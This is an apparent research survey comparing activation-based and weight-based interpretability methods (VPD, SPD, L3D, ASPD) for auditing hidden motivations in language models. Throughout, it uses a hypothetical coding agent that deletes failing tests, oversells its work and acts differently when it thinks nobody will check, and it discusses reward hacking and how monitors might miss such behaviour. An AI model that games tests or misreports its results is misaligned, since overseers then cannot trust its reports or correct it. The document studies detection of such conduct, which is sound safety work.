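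Reinforcement learning on varied tasks has no single topic, so this method might miss a motivation that such training produced. The finding may also help explain why AuditBench models trained on transcripts are hard to audit. Half of their training conversations were ordinary, whereas the other models learned from documents that all described the same quirk. Minder and colleagues say the mechanism behind the traces remains unclear. They found a constant shift that represents a topic and can steer a model, but did not establish which weights produce it or how later layers use it.

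### The case for activations

These gaps may not matter to someone who only wants a warning or a way to intervene. The toxic persona unit gave a warning before the misalignment tests did, and subtracting its direction suppressed the misbehaviour. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, presents persona vectors as a tool for monitoring and controlling traits without retraining the model.

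Activation-based methods can also go beyond single directions. Circuit tracing with transcoders connects units across layers to study what computes a unit and what uses its output. Its explanations share the weaknesses of transcoders, but researchers already use it on models far larger than any they have fully decomposed.

One commenter on the essay by Chughtai and Bushnaq argued that activations are a good place to start because a layer's activations contain all the information the model needs for its prediction. Another argued that knowing which human concepts a model represents would be valuable even if the model organised them differently. For example, an auditor would learn something important from finding that an agent represents "nobody will check this" just before it deletes a test, whatever the underlying mechanism.

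### The case for weights

The case for weights starts from Chughtai and Bushnaq's objection that activations contain structure the model never uses, some of which comes from the data. Suppose a model receives two numbers, x and y, and treats them as independent, but every input in the data lies on a complicated curve. The curve will show up in the activations, and a researcher may mistake it for something the model uses. Lee Sharkey of Goodfire gives another example in *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Activations for cats in different positions may form a separate group for each position, even if the network only uses the fact that there is a cat.

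This could easily happen with motivations. If an agent oversells its work mostly on long tasks, a direction that separates oversold reports from honest ones might mainly represent task length. A monitor that used this direction would then miss overselling on short tasks.

Activations can also contain by-products that the network doesn't use. In another of Chughtai and Bushnaq's examples, a layer uses ten neurons to approximate x², and the next layer uses only one weighted sum of them, which corresponds to one direction in a ten-dimensional space. The other nine dimensions also vary with x, but nothing uses them. The outgoing weights show which direction matters, but the activations alone don't. A commenter pointed out that the direction can also be found from gradients. Chughtai and Bushnaq agreed, but noted that gradients contain information about later computation that isn't in the activations.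 The disagreement is therefore partly about which methods count as activation-based.

Researchers can test whether a model uses a direction by changing the activations along it and watching the output, but this test can also mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that such a change can have the intended effect by activating a pathway that is normally dormant. Suppose a layer has two activations. The first is 2 on some inputs and 0 on others, but it has no effect on later layers. The second is always 0, but a positive value would make the agent more likely to delete a test. An experimenter takes an input with activations (0, 0) and copies over the part of (2, 0) that lies along the direction (1, 1). That part is (1, 1), so the second activation becomes positive and the agent deletes the test. The experimenter may conclude that the model uses (1, 1) to decide whether to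 delete a test, although the second activation never changes in normal use.

Studying the weights may also help when one function takes many forms. The podcast's show notes suggest that deception might appear as many different input directions, which would be hard to identify as one concept with a sparse autoencoder. They also suggest that parameter decomposition might isolate the function more easily, but nobody has tested this on deception.

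### Interference between weights

Even with good features, the weights are hard to interpret directly. Suppose one part of a network writes the direction u to the residual stream and a later part reads the direction v. The strength of their direct connection, called a virtual weight, is the dot product v · u. A residual stream with only two dimensions could hold three such pairs, where the parts in each pair write and read the same direction of length 1 and the three directions are 120 degrees apart. The virtual weight is then 1 within each pair and −0.5 between the writer in one pair and the reader in another, even if that connection serves no purpose.

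In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) at Anthropic looked for such connections in a one-layer model. They rewrote its 2.9 million weights as about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, transcoder units and outputs. After "ACETYLCHOLIN", the model correctly predicts "E". But the largest virtual weight from the last token, "IN", to any output makes "utions" more likely, even though "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this connection affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse.

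The team scored each virtual weight by its effectiveness, an estimate of how far removing it would change the output probabilities:

effectiveness = ½ · average of Var_p(a).

Here a is the list of amounts that the virtual weight adds to the scores of the possible next tokens, and Var_p is the variance of those amounts under the model's predicted probabilities p. Adding 4 to the score of a token with a probability of 0.0001 gives an effectiveness of about 0.0008. Adding 1 to the score of a token with a probability of 0.3 gives 0.105, over a hundred times as much. A large connection can therefore have almost no influence when other parts of the model have already made the token it promotes very unlikely.

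The team also measured each virtual weight's helpfulness, or how much removing it raises the model's loss. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, but those in the middle of the range were a mix of helpful and harmful. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only 0.01, yet nearly half of a random sample were helpful on average. Keeping only the weights whose benefit was statistically clear would leave tens of millions of connections to interpret in a one-layer model.

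Turner, Wu and Batson suspect that the problem lies in their choice of parts and that a better choice would leave far fewer connections that matter. Parameter decomposition might supply better parts, but they expect similar interference between the components that APD and VPD find. VPD decides which subcomponents matter by ablating them on real inputs, so a large but useless connection need not distort its results on those inputs. It could still mislead researchers who read connections straight from the weights to predict behaviour on inputs they haven't run. If a component for apparent success appears to take its input from a component that detects missing supervision, that connection could be large but useless, as in the "utions" example.

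### Evidence that would favour weights

A weight-based method could give one convincing result by finding a motivation in the weights before any prompt had brought it out. The toxic persona unit became more active on ordinary test prompts before the model had given a misaligned answer, so activations can already provide early evidence. To go further, a weight-based method would have to find a disposition that leaves no readable trace in the activations on any prompt the auditors have tried.

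To test this, one team could train several models to pursue a hidden outcome only under a rare condition, and train others on the same tasks without a hidden outcome. A second team would decompose the models without knowing which had a hidden outcome, and write down any outcome they found and its condition before anyone ran a prompt that met the condition. Testing the models without a hidden outcome would show how often interference produces a false discovery. For comparison, auditors with activation-based tools and auditors limited to conversation would get the same amount of time and computing power. Current VPD would probably fail, because it can't identify a part that its training text never activates. The second team might do better by starting from weight differences, or by using a component's reading direction to work out what would trigger it.

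Researchers could more easily obtain a correct prediction outside the data they used to find a component. They could decompose an agent on coding tasks alone and then predict its behaviour elsewhere, such as in summaries of unfinished experiments. They could also predict how likely a check must be before the agent stops deleting tests. Other researchers would predict the same behaviours using a persona vector or an autoencoder unit from the same coding data. The most informative cases would be those where the two sets of predictions differ, for example because the activation direction is strongly present but the weights imply that nothing downstream will use it.

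## Circuits that are active on almost every token

Parameter decomposition tells two parts of a network apart by finding inputs on which the model needs one but not the other. In the small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, such inputs are common, because the model needs the average subcomponent at only about 2% of token positions. But a motivation such as the desire to appear successful could influence every line an agent writes.

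A commenter raised this problem when the developers announced VPD on a forum in May 2026. The commenter understood the method to rely on each component affecting only a small subset of tokens, but guessed that the circuits most worth interpreting are useful on many tokens, such as those behind a deceptive character's attempts not to get caught, or behind reasoning that steers a story towards a happy outcome. A model might use such circuits on about one token in 10,000 of pretraining text, but far more often after post-training if they had come to drive its own deception. The commenter saw no clear solution, because little in a transformer seems very sparse.

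One of the developers replied that VPD can find components that a model needs at many positions, and gave an example from the small language model. The developer conceded that VPD would have trouble telling circuits apart if a layer had many that the model used at every position of every prompt. If the circuits are sometimes idle, separating them lowers the training loss, so in theory VPD should do it, unless the model always uses them together. The developer did not know whether VPD could currently separate two circuits under realistic conditions if both were active on a large share of tokens.

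### The previous-token pair

The developer's example comes from the second layer's attention. Many language models have a head that attends mainly to the previous token. In this model, one of the layer's six heads puts about 60% of its attention on that token, and several others also favour recent tokens. VPD found 15 query subcomponents and 48 key subcomponents in use in the layer. The query subcomponent with the largest weights is important at 96.7% of positions, and the key subcomponent with the largest weights at 99.8%.

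These two subcomponents work as a pair. A head's attention score for an earlier token is a sum of contributions from every pairing of a query subcomponent with a key subcomponent:

contribution = (v_q · x_now) · (u_qᵀ R_τ u_k) · (v_k · x_earlier).

Here x_now and x_earlier are the activations entering the layer at the two positions, v_q and v_k are the reading directions, and u_q and u_k are the portions of the writing directions that belong to that head. R_τ is a rotation that depends on the distance τ between the two tokens. Raising a token's score by 3 multiplies its attention relative to the other tokens by e³, or about 20. Both members of the pair respond on almost every token, so the middle factor largely determines which tokens they direct attention towards. In several heads, this factor is large at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones.

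Bushnaq and colleagues confirmed the pair's role with two kinds of ablation. They first removed different query subcomponents and measured each head's average attention to tokens at each distance. Removing the almost always active one greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing any of the others had no distinguishable effect. They then kept all the subcomponents but deleted the pair's contribution to the attention scores on individual prompts. This destroyed attention to recent tokens in every head where it had been strong or moderate. The second test is more specific because the query subcomponent can still interact with other keys.

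The example shows that VPD can find a mechanism that is nearly always in use and that no single head contains. The harder case in the objection is separating two nearly constant circuits within the same matrix. The example doesn't settle that case, because one member of the pair is in the query matrix and the other is in the key matrix.

The same query subcomponent also works with a second key subcomponent, which is important at 16% of positions. Those positions are mostly punctuation, brackets and newlines, along with common words such as "the" and "and". This pairing is strongest at longer distances and directs attention back to earlier boundaries in the text. When the model closes the bracket in "< u , v", the query subcomponent at "v" interacts with both key subcomponents at "<". The model may be reusing one query for two purposes. Or the query subcomponent may contain two circuits, one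 for recent tokens and one for boundaries, which VPD did not separate because both are almost always in use.

If a motivation were constantly active, the components it works with might be easier to find than the motivation. For example, a component that always favours apparent success might lead the model to delete a test only when another component detects missing supervision. VPD could isolate this second component because the model would need it less often.

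### What VPD gains by separating two circuits

Suppose that one circuit uses the first number of an input and another uses the second. The matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) can then be split in two ways. The separated split has one part for each number. The mixed split has one part that reads and writes the direction (1, 1) and another that reads and writes (1, −1), and it needs both parts whenever either number is nonzero, unless the two numbers are equal or opposite.

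If the model uses each circuit on a fraction f of tokens, independently of the other, the separated split needs an average of 2f parts per token. The mixed split needs both parts whenever at least one circuit is in use, which happens on 1 − (1 − f)² of tokens, so it needs an average of 2(1 − (1 − f)²) parts per token. Separation therefore saves an average of 2f(1 − f) parts per token, which is a fraction (1 − f)/(2 − f) of the parts the mixed split needs.

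| Share of tokens on which the model uses each circuit | Parts per token, separated | Parts per token, mixed | Saving in parts | Saving as a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.020 | 0.040 | 0.020 | 50% |
| 10% | 0.200 | 0.380 | 0.180 | 47% |
| 50% | 1.000 | 1.500 | 0.500 | 33% |
| 90% | 1.800 | 1.980 | 0.180 | 9% |
| 99% | 1.980 | 2.000 | 0.020 | 1% |

Training responds to the absolute saving, which is the same at 99% as at 1%, so the problem is smaller than the percentages suggest. But at 99%, VPD gets the saving only if its importance network learns to recognise the few positions where one circuit is idle. If the network predicts an importance of 1 everywhere, both splits count as using 2 parts per token and neither has an advantage. At 1%, predicting 0 everywhere would damage the output wherever the model needed a circuit, so the reconstruction losses push the network to learn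 to recognise those positions.

Whether or not the two circuits are independent, the saving equals the fraction of tokens on which the model uses exactly one of them. If the model always uses both or neither, the saving is zero, however rare the circuits are. Two circuits that are each active independently on 90% of tokens are therefore easier to separate than two that are active on 1% of tokens but always together.

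Two frequent circuits that write in the same direction are also hard to separate, because a single rank-one piece can contain both. VPD's frequency penalty is meant to split such pieces, but it works only when the circuits rarely coincide. In a batch of 1,024 positions, if two independent circuits are each active on 1% of tokens, the frequency penalty is 0.070 when they are separate and 0.088 when they are merged, so it favours separating them. If each is active on 99% of tokens, the penalty is 19.8 when they are separate and 10.0 when they are merged. Merging them then also reduces the importance penalty from 1.98 to 1.00, so both penalties favour the merger.

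Researchers could test how much this matters by building a toy network with two known circuits, varying how often each is needed and how often both are needed at once, and recording when VPD stops recovering them. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

Sparse autoencoders also have difficulty with units that are active on a large share of inputs. *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not* proposes that activations contain a small, dense component that the model needs but that is unsuited to a sparse description. It adds a low-rank path alongside the autoencoder to absorb this component. In layer 12 of the language model Gemma-2-2B, a rank-24 path reduced the number of densely active units by up to 84%, and the remaining units did better on tests of how well they isolate concepts. VPD could treat constantly active machinery in a similar way. But if a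 motivation were constantly active too, it would also be absorbed and left out of the otherwise cleaner decomposition.

### How often a motivation would affect the output

A circuit can be active on many tokens but important on only a few of them. Bushnaq and colleagues found a query subcomponent that responds strongly to most linking verbs, such as "is" and "seemed". It is usually important only after words like "it", "there" and "here", as in "there is a problem". After "she" or "they", it is typically just as active, but removing it has little effect because the earlier text contains no key for it to match.

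An agent might likewise keep track of whether anyone could catch it cheating, but only use this information to choose its output when it is deciding whether to cheat. VPD would then mark the circuit as important at relatively few positions. Some of these would come before the decision, because a part is also important at an earlier position if later predictions depend on what it computed there.

A circuit could also matter slightly at every position and greatly at a few. VPD currently handles this poorly because its importances are mostly close to 0 or 1. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest training the importance network to predict how accurate a reconstruction has to be before each subcomponent is worth including. A researcher could then choose a low accuracy and see only the positions where a motivation had a large effect.

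Measuring reward hacking would help show which pattern is realistic. In the forum discussion of how models learn to cheat their graders, the person who raised the question suspected that particular contexts trigger large, isolated changes. They also guessed that the activations contain a single direction meaning roughly "hack the reward now", similar to the one other researchers have found for refusing requests. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have tested this by comparing a reward-hacking model with its predecessor token by token.

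The closest evidence comes from *Sparse but Critical* (2026), which compares models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which are based on checks a program can do, such as whether an answer is correct. It finds that training substantially changes the next-token probabilities at only a few positions. The study measures each change with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetrical relative of KL divergence that compares each distribution with the average of the two, and counts values above 0.1 as high and values below 0.01 as low. For two possible tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, making the probabilities equal gives a divergence of about 0.05, and swapping the original probabilities gives about 0.19.

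*Sparse but Critical* suggests that where the large changes occur depends more on a token's role in the chain of reasoning than on the word itself. "The" is among the most common tokens at positions with high divergence, yet divergence is low at the vast majority of positions where "the" appears. If reward hacking follows the same pattern, researchers would have to compare the two models' probabilities in context, because looking for suspicious words such as "delete" would not find it.

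This result is encouraging for decomposing the weight difference, because VPD can separate changes that matter at only a few positions. It is less informative about the complete weights, because a motivation that the model already had before training could be important on every token without producing any divergence between the two models. Small changes can also add up, since the KL divergence between two models over a whole text is the expected sum of the divergences at each token. A divergence of 0.002 at each of 1,000 tokens contributes as much as a divergence of 1 at each of two tokens. A model could therefore drift towards cheating without the decision being visible at any single token.

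### Motivations that are too rare to find

The commenter's estimate for pretraining text suggests the opposite problem, a circuit that is needed on too few tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues tested their decomposition against adversarial masks in batches of 128 texts with 512 tokens each. A circuit needed on one token in 10,000 would be important at about six or seven positions per batch, while one needed on one token in 10 million would be important about once in every 150 batches. Even if VPD isolated the rarer circuit perfectly, its subcomponents would have an average importance of about one in 10 million. That is a tenth of the team's cut-off of one in a million, so a researcher who discarded everything under the cut-off would lose the circuit.

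The less often a model's output depends on a circuit, the smaller both VPD's penalty for including the circuit and the error from leaving it out, so rarity doesn't necessarily make the penalty outweigh the error. But training has few examples from which to learn a rare circuit's directions and predict when the output depends on it. The circuit's weights may stay in the residual or be scattered among subcomponents that have other functions, where labels based on common examples wouldn't cover them.

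An auditor who decomposed a post-trained agent on ordinary web text could miss a motivation that influences the agent throughout its programming sessions but rarely affects its predictions on recipes and news articles.

### How the choice of text changes both problems

Decomposing the agent on transcripts of its own work could help, because the motivation should be important more often there. But the agent may also need the same machinery for understanding instructions, planning and using tools throughout those transcripts. If this machinery and the motivation are important at all the same positions, VPD's training objective doesn't favor separating them.

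Adding ordinary text doesn't fix this. Suppose transcripts make up 1% of the data, and the agent needs both its planning machinery and its motivation throughout them but needs neither in the other 99%. Each is important on only 1% of tokens, but no token requires exactly one of them, so the separated and mixed splits receive the same penalty of 0.02 parts per token.

The data has to include situations that require the planning machinery or the motivation, but not both. For example, half of the tokens might come from sessions in which the agent needs both, and half from sessions in which it plans a repair that a user has specified in detail, so that the motivation doesn't affect what it writes. The planning machinery is then important on all tokens and the motivation on half of them. The separated split needs an average of 1.5 parts per token and the mixed split needs 2, so VPD uses 25% fewer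 parts per token by separating them, even though the planning machinery is always in use. The motivation can be active in the second set of sessions, as long as removing it there wouldn't change the output.

| Text used for the decomposition | Risk that the motivation is too rare | Risk that it stays mixed with other circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | High, especially for behaviour that appears only in agents | Lower for circuits that do occur, since they appear in varied contexts |
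| Agent transcripts | Low if the transcripts include the behaviour | High if the agent needs the same circuits throughout |
| Contrasting situations | Low if the researchers can trigger the behaviour | Lower for the circuits that the contrasts pull apart |

Contrasting situations are best for testing a suspected motivation. For an open-ended search, researchers would need agent transcripts that cover a broad range of tasks, users and levels of supervision, in the hope that some of these differences separate the motivation from the abilities it uses.

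Even with well-chosen contrasts, the current grouping procedure would not connect parts of a motivation that act at different token positions. Counting how often two components are important in the same session, as well as at the same token, might reveal the connection. Components that are important in every session, such as the previous-token pair, would coincide with every other component, so session-level counts would be least informative for them.

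## The cost of decomposing large models, and attempts to lower it

Transcripts that set a motivation against other circuits have to come from a model that can act as an agent. The four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed can continue "The princess lost", but it almost certainly can't repair a program. Decomposing a motivation like the coding agent's will require a much larger model, and larger models take more compute to decompose.

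### Why a motivation may need a large model

An agent that deletes a failing test in order to appear successful has to represent that the test is failing, that deleting it would hide the failure, and that somebody might check. A model without these representations could still learn to delete tests, but it wouldn't do so less often as the chance of a check rose, so the habit would be a poor candidate for a motivation.

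Reinforcement learning also has few successes to reinforce in a weak model. If a task earns a reward only when all ten of its steps go right, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds in about 35% of attempts. One that gets each step right half the time succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts, so training rarely strengthens any way of succeeding, honest or not.

A simple task can be studied in a small network. The maze-solving network has only 3.5 million parameters and still steers towards cheese, so testing whether parameter decomposition can recover a goal at all would take little compute. But this test could not reveal a wish to look successful to a human examiner, since the network has no information about people. A more realistic subject would be the eight-billion-parameter model that *ACLArena* trained by reinforcement learning, which is about 120 times as large as the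 one Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed.

### What a run has to store

A full-size component of a 768-by-768 matrix contains 589,824 numbers. A rank-one subcomponent contains 1,536, which is 384 times fewer. This ratio grows with the width of the model, reaching 2,048 for a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix.

Larger matrices also need more subcomponents. The VPD run used 512 or 1,024 for each attention matrix and 3,072 or 3,584 for each MLP matrix. The 38,912 subcomponents contain about 121 million numbers, a little over four times as many as the weights they describe. If researchers increase the number of subcomponents in proportion to width, that ratio stays the same in a larger model. Storing the subcomponents is therefore no longer the obstacle it was for APD.

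Most of the memory goes to the machinery that finds the parts. The figures below follow from the dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues give.

| Stored during the VPD run | Millions of numbers |
|---|---|
| The 24 weight matrices | 28 |
| The subcomponents | 121 |
| The importance network | 539 |
| The adversary's mask settings | 1,275 |

The last row is so large because the adversary stores a separate setting for every subcomponent at each of 512 positions in each of 64 texts. The optimisers also store two running averages for every number they adjust, which roughly triples the figures in the last three rows.

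### The importance network

The importance network takes in the activations that enter every decomposed matrix. In each layer of the small model, five matrices receive 768 numbers and one receives 3,072, so the input from four layers has a length of

4 × (5 × 768 + 3,072) = 27,648.

Qwen-3-8B, an open model with about eight billion parameters, has 36 layers with seven matrices each. Six of these receive 4,096 numbers and one receives 12,288, so the same sum gives

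36 × (6 × 4,096 + 12,288) = 1,327,104.

The importance network's input is 48 times as long for Qwen-3-8B as for the small model, and the network first has to compress it into a shorter vector. For the small model, that vector had 2,048 entries. Bushnaq and colleagues made it wider than the model's residual stream because it has to hold information about all the activations at once. At the same ratio, the vector for Qwen-3-8B would have about 10,900 entries. The first matrix of the importance network would have about 14.5 billion weights, more than Qwen-3-8B itself.

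Researchers could predict importances with a narrower network, or with a separate one for each layer, but the predictions might be worse. Bushnaq and colleagues already consider their network relatively simple for a difficult task, and suspect that a more sophisticated one would predict importances more accurately.

### The training run

VPD training ran for 400,000 steps on batches of 64 texts with 512 tokens each. The total was 13.1 billion tokens, a quarter of the number used to train the model. Before the main run, 400 warm-up steps adjusted only the subcomponents so that they roughly added up to the weights. The learning rate began at 0.00005 and fell to a tenth of that.

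Each step runs the language model five times. One run uses the intact weights to get the target probabilities, one uses random masks, and three use adversarial masks. The four masked runs also require a backward pass to calculate gradients, which typically takes about twice as much computation as the run itself.

The published settings don't include the hardware or computing time, but the computation needed to train a network is approximately proportional to its number of weights multiplied by the number of training tokens. That product is about 7.1 × 10¹⁸ for the importance network and about 3.5 × 10¹⁸ for the language model. By this rough estimate, training the importance network took about twice as much computation as training the language model, and the masked runs required more. The ratio could be lower for a large model if the number of tokens needed for decomposition grows more slowly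 than the number needed for pretraining.

A new model is also likely to need several runs. The training recipe from Bushnaq and colleagues lists six settings that usually have to be adjusted, of which the importance penalty's coefficient, the main learning rate and the adversary's learning rate need the most tuning. Researchers can't stop a run as soon as they see too many active subcomponents, because that number starts high and keeps falling as the penalty's exponent falls. Deeper models may need more adversarial updates at each step, and every extra update adds a forward and backward pass.

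The targeted version of VPD needs fewer computing resources because it recovers only the parts that matter for chosen inputs. Other researchers have made larger changes to the method.

### SPD on GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, has 85 million weights in its 72 attention and MLP matrices, about three times as many as the model that VPD decomposed. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) applied SPD to GPT-2 small with a dataset of just two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and a similar one about Tiger Woods and golf.

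The original SPD predicts a subcomponent's importance from the activations at one token position. In a sentence that mentions a river bank and then a bank manager, it might have to give a subcomponent the same importance at both occurrences of "bank", even if only the second occurrence affects the next word. Christensen and Smith added a small attention network so that the prediction could also depend on the surrounding tokens.

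The decomposition used 96 subcomponents. In the first layer's MLP, two were active only on the basketball player's name and one only on "Woods". To test them, Christensen and Smith removed the corresponding directions from the original weight matrix W:

W → W − (ûᵀWv̂)·ûv̂ᵀ,

where û and v̂ are a subcomponent's writing and reading directions, scaled to length 1. For example, if W has rows (2, 5) and (0, 3), û is (1, 0) and v̂ is (0, 1), the edit changes the 5 to 0 and leaves the other entries alone. In GPT-2 small, such edits sharply reduced the probability of the correct sport for one athlete and had much less effect on the other. After the golf edit, the model could still name Tiger Woods when the prompt asked for the most famous athlete in golf. The edit had apparently blocked the route from athlete to sport but not the route back.

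This edit is precise, but two sentences are little evidence about the rest of the model. Christensen and Smith also found that a decomposition this narrow can build a new circuit from its spare components instead of describing the existing one. They tried to prevent this by masking a random selection of layers at a time. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that no application of SPD had measured reconstruction under adversarial ablations.

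A toy experiment in the same paper shows why that matters. Christensen and Smith decomposed a two-layer transformer that had learned to find an earlier token and copy the one after it. The decomposed model's output was nearly the same as the original's, with a KL divergence of only about 0.0001, but it attended to the text differently, with a divergence of 0.385 in the first layer's attention.

### Local loss landscape decomposition

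Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, introduced L3D, which decomposes gradients instead of weights and works without masks or the importance network. For each input, L3D picks another input at random and uses the model's output on it as a reference. It then computes the gradient of the difference between the two outputs, which shows how changing each weight would move the first output towards or away from the reference.

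If the model doesn't use a circuit on an input, small changes to that circuit shouldn't affect the output. L3D therefore looks for directions in parameter space such that a few of them can approximately rebuild each gradient:

∇D ≈ V_out · top-k(V_in · ∇D).

V_in turns the gradient into one score per direction, top-k keeps the scores furthest from zero, and V_out turns the kept scores back into changes to the weights. The method restricts the directions to low rank because learning full-rank ones would take an extreme amount of computing resources. Memory can still be a problem because each gradient has one number for every weight in the model.

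On the toy model that compresses five inputs into two dimensions, L3D found directions almost parallel to the correct ones. Its reconstruction error was 19%, which Chrisman and colleagues attribute to interference between inputs. Moving the weights along one direction mainly affected the output for the corresponding input, and moving them far enough switched that computation off. Chrisman and colleagues warn that switching off a computation is less straightforward in networks with more complicated loss landscapes.

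This saving has drawbacks, because L3D's directions don't have to add up to the model's weights, and because a gradient describes only small changes. Chrisman and colleagues defend using gradients because they often predict the effects of larger changes in current models, but APD's results with attention suggest that the approximation can fail badly in important cases. L3D also doesn't train its directions to withstand ablation, so it has no direct equivalent of VPD's guarantee that unimportant parts can be removed in any combination. Chrisman and colleagues also applied L3D to a real transformer and a convolutional network, but they call those results preliminary.

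### Components tied to activations

Cao and colleagues decomposed the largest model. Their method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), jointly learns a sparse dictionary of activation features and a set of rank-one weight components. Each component is paired with its own feature and is switched on only when that feature is active. Ideally, the method would test how every feature affects every component, but with 36,864 of each, that would take about 1.4 billion tests per training step. Pairing them in advance avoids these tests.

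Let x be the input to a weight matrix and y its output. Let s_c be 1 if feature c is active and 0 otherwise. The two main terms of the loss are

L = average of |y − Σ_c s_c·(v_c · x)·u_c|² + average of |r − r̂|²,

where r is the residual stream and r̂ is its reconstruction from the active features. The first term makes the active components reproduce what the matrix does, and the second makes the features describe the activations. Both errors are measured inside the model, so the learning signal doesn't have to pass back through all the later layers as it does in VPD. ASPD also needs no adversary.

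Cao and colleagues compared the methods on one matrix from each of three models, using the intruder test, on which guessing scores 0.20.

| Matrix | ASPD | VPD | VPD with the first ASPD term added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, first MLP layer | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Gemma-2-2B, an MLP layer | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Qwen-3-8B, an attention layer | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

They also tested whether deleting components would change a chosen activation feature without disturbing others. On Qwen-3-8B, deleting ASPD's components was 6.7 times as selective as deleting the same number of its components at random. For VPD, the figure was 0.9. Without the comparison to random deletions, the gap is smaller, with selectivity scores of 0.053 for ASPD and 0.020 for VPD.

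Cao and colleagues' test may understate how well VPD works. They used the same loss coefficients for all three models, although Bushnaq and colleagues consider the importance coefficient one of the most sensitive settings. Cao and colleagues also trained on two billion tokens instead of 13 billion, with a smaller importance network. Even so, a method that scores near chance without careful tuning is hard to use on large models, where every attempt takes a lot of compute.

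ASPD scales partly because it drops two of VPD's requirements. Its components don't have to add up to the weight matrix, and the inactive ones don't have to be removable in any combination. Cao and colleagues left out the losses for these properties because the losses had mixed or negative effects on their measures. But VPD relies on these properties to rule out decompositions that only imitate the model. ASPD's main experiments test whether components are interpretable and useful for editing, but don't test them against an adversary.

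Researchers have used the method to decompose all of GPT-2 small, training 442,368 components on four GPUs. The components contain about a billion numbers, 12 times as many as the matrices they describe. Cao and colleagues used them to re-examine a circuit that completes sentences such as "After Mary and John talked, John gave a book to" with the name that appears only once. In one attention head, they found a query component that responds to names and a key component that responds to tokens after names. Removing the pair suppressed the head's usual attention pattern. They found several such mechanisms, but they had an established map of the circuit to guide them, and nobody has a comparable map for a motivation.

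| Work | Largest model | What it decomposed | Adversarial test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bushnaq and colleagues | 67 million parameters | All 24 attention and MLP matrices | Yes |
| Christensen and Smith | GPT-2 small | Parts needed for two sentences | No |
| Chrisman and colleagues | A real transformer and a convolutional network | Gradients with respect to the weights | Not part of the method |
| Cao and colleagues, whole model | GPT-2 small | All 72 attention and MLP matrices | Not in the main experiments |
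| Cao and colleagues, single matrix | Qwen-3-8B | One attention matrix | Not in the main experiments |

The unfinished VPD run by bigsnarfdude used a larger model still, with 13 billion parameters, but covered only ten matrices.

### Problems that faster hardware would not solve

At a typical position, the small language model needs about 205 of its 9,972 subcomponents. Even an adversary that could only keep or entirely remove each of the others would have about 10²⁹⁴⁰ combinations to try. No computer could check them all, so the test depends heavily on how well the adversary searches. Bushnaq and colleagues call their current search relatively primitive, and their decomposition still fails when the search runs for longer.

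They suggest focusing on combinations that are likely to matter, such as the sets of subcomponents needed for other texts in the same batch. This would directly test whether the subcomponents that explain one text disrupt the explanation of another.

VPD is also limited by its nearly binary importances. Researchers can use the few fractional values to drop the least important parts to some extent, but VPD doesn't train the values for this. A reliably coarser or finer account of a large model may therefore require another run with a different penalty.

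It is also unclear what should count as one part. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a theoretical network in which a single rank-one piece can hold eight circuits that are never used together. VPD's frequency penalty favours splitting such pieces, but simplicity as a criterion may fail in other ways that the penalty doesn't address.

The underlying difficulty is that VPD tries to shorten the description of the weights a model uses, while the researchers want a short description of the computation. Two sets of weights can be equally simple to write down even though their parts interact in very different ways. Suppose part A adds 3 to a neuron's input, part B subtracts 2, and the neuron sets negative totals to zero. A raises the neuron's output by 3 when B is absent but only by 1 when B is present, so neither part's effect can be described without the other. The number of pairs that might interact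 grows quickly, from 45 with ten active parts to 4,950 with 100.

Bushnaq and colleagues found particularly many interactions in the second layer's MLP, and suspect this may be a sign that the layer's decomposition is flawed.

### Labelling thousands of parts

Automatic labelling is one of the cheaper steps. Bushnaq and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro label the 10,000 subcomponents that were active most often. They gave it text excerpts and lists of the tokens that tended to appear in the text or in the predictions when each subcomponent was active. If the number of subcomponents in use grew in proportion to a model's depth and width, Qwen-3-8B would have about 480,000, and labelling them all would be a large job but possible.

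The labels are less informative than their number suggests. Each is about eight words long, even for a subcomponent with two unrelated roles. They are also based on when a subcomponent is active and what the model predicts there, not on what changes when it is removed. A component that favours apparent success could easily be labelled "summaries of completed work". Subcomponents outside the top 10,000 got no label because they were active too rarely to provide enough examples. These might include subcomponents behind a motivation that affects the model only in unusual situations.

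Tracing circuits takes more work than labeling subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues traced small parts of their two main attribution graphs by hand. A graph of 150 subcomponents contains 11,175 possible pairs. A coding agent's decision to delete a test could also depend on thousands of tokens of earlier work. The team plans to automate the tracing, but any automated method would have to avoid repeating the errors in the labels.

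### Whether the method is ready

Bushnaq and colleagues described parameter decomposition as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale to models people care about" when they announced VPD on a forum in May 2026. This claim has some support. Rank-one parts have greatly reduced the storage problem, and the same procedure works on attention and MLP matrices. The targeted version has also produced clean edits in a twelve-layer model.

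Bushnaq and colleagues call their model small and expect scaling up to reveal unforeseen problems. They also say it is unclear whether the decomposition is robust enough to let researchers combine explanations of single prompts into a broader account. Work on a motivation would require such an account.

The claim is reasonable if it means researchers should start trying VPD on larger models, but too optimistic if it means they could already trust a decomposition of a capable agent. The results on Qwen-3-8B show that rank-one components can be interpretable in a model of that size, but those results come from a method without VPD's safeguards, and VPD did poorly in the same comparison.

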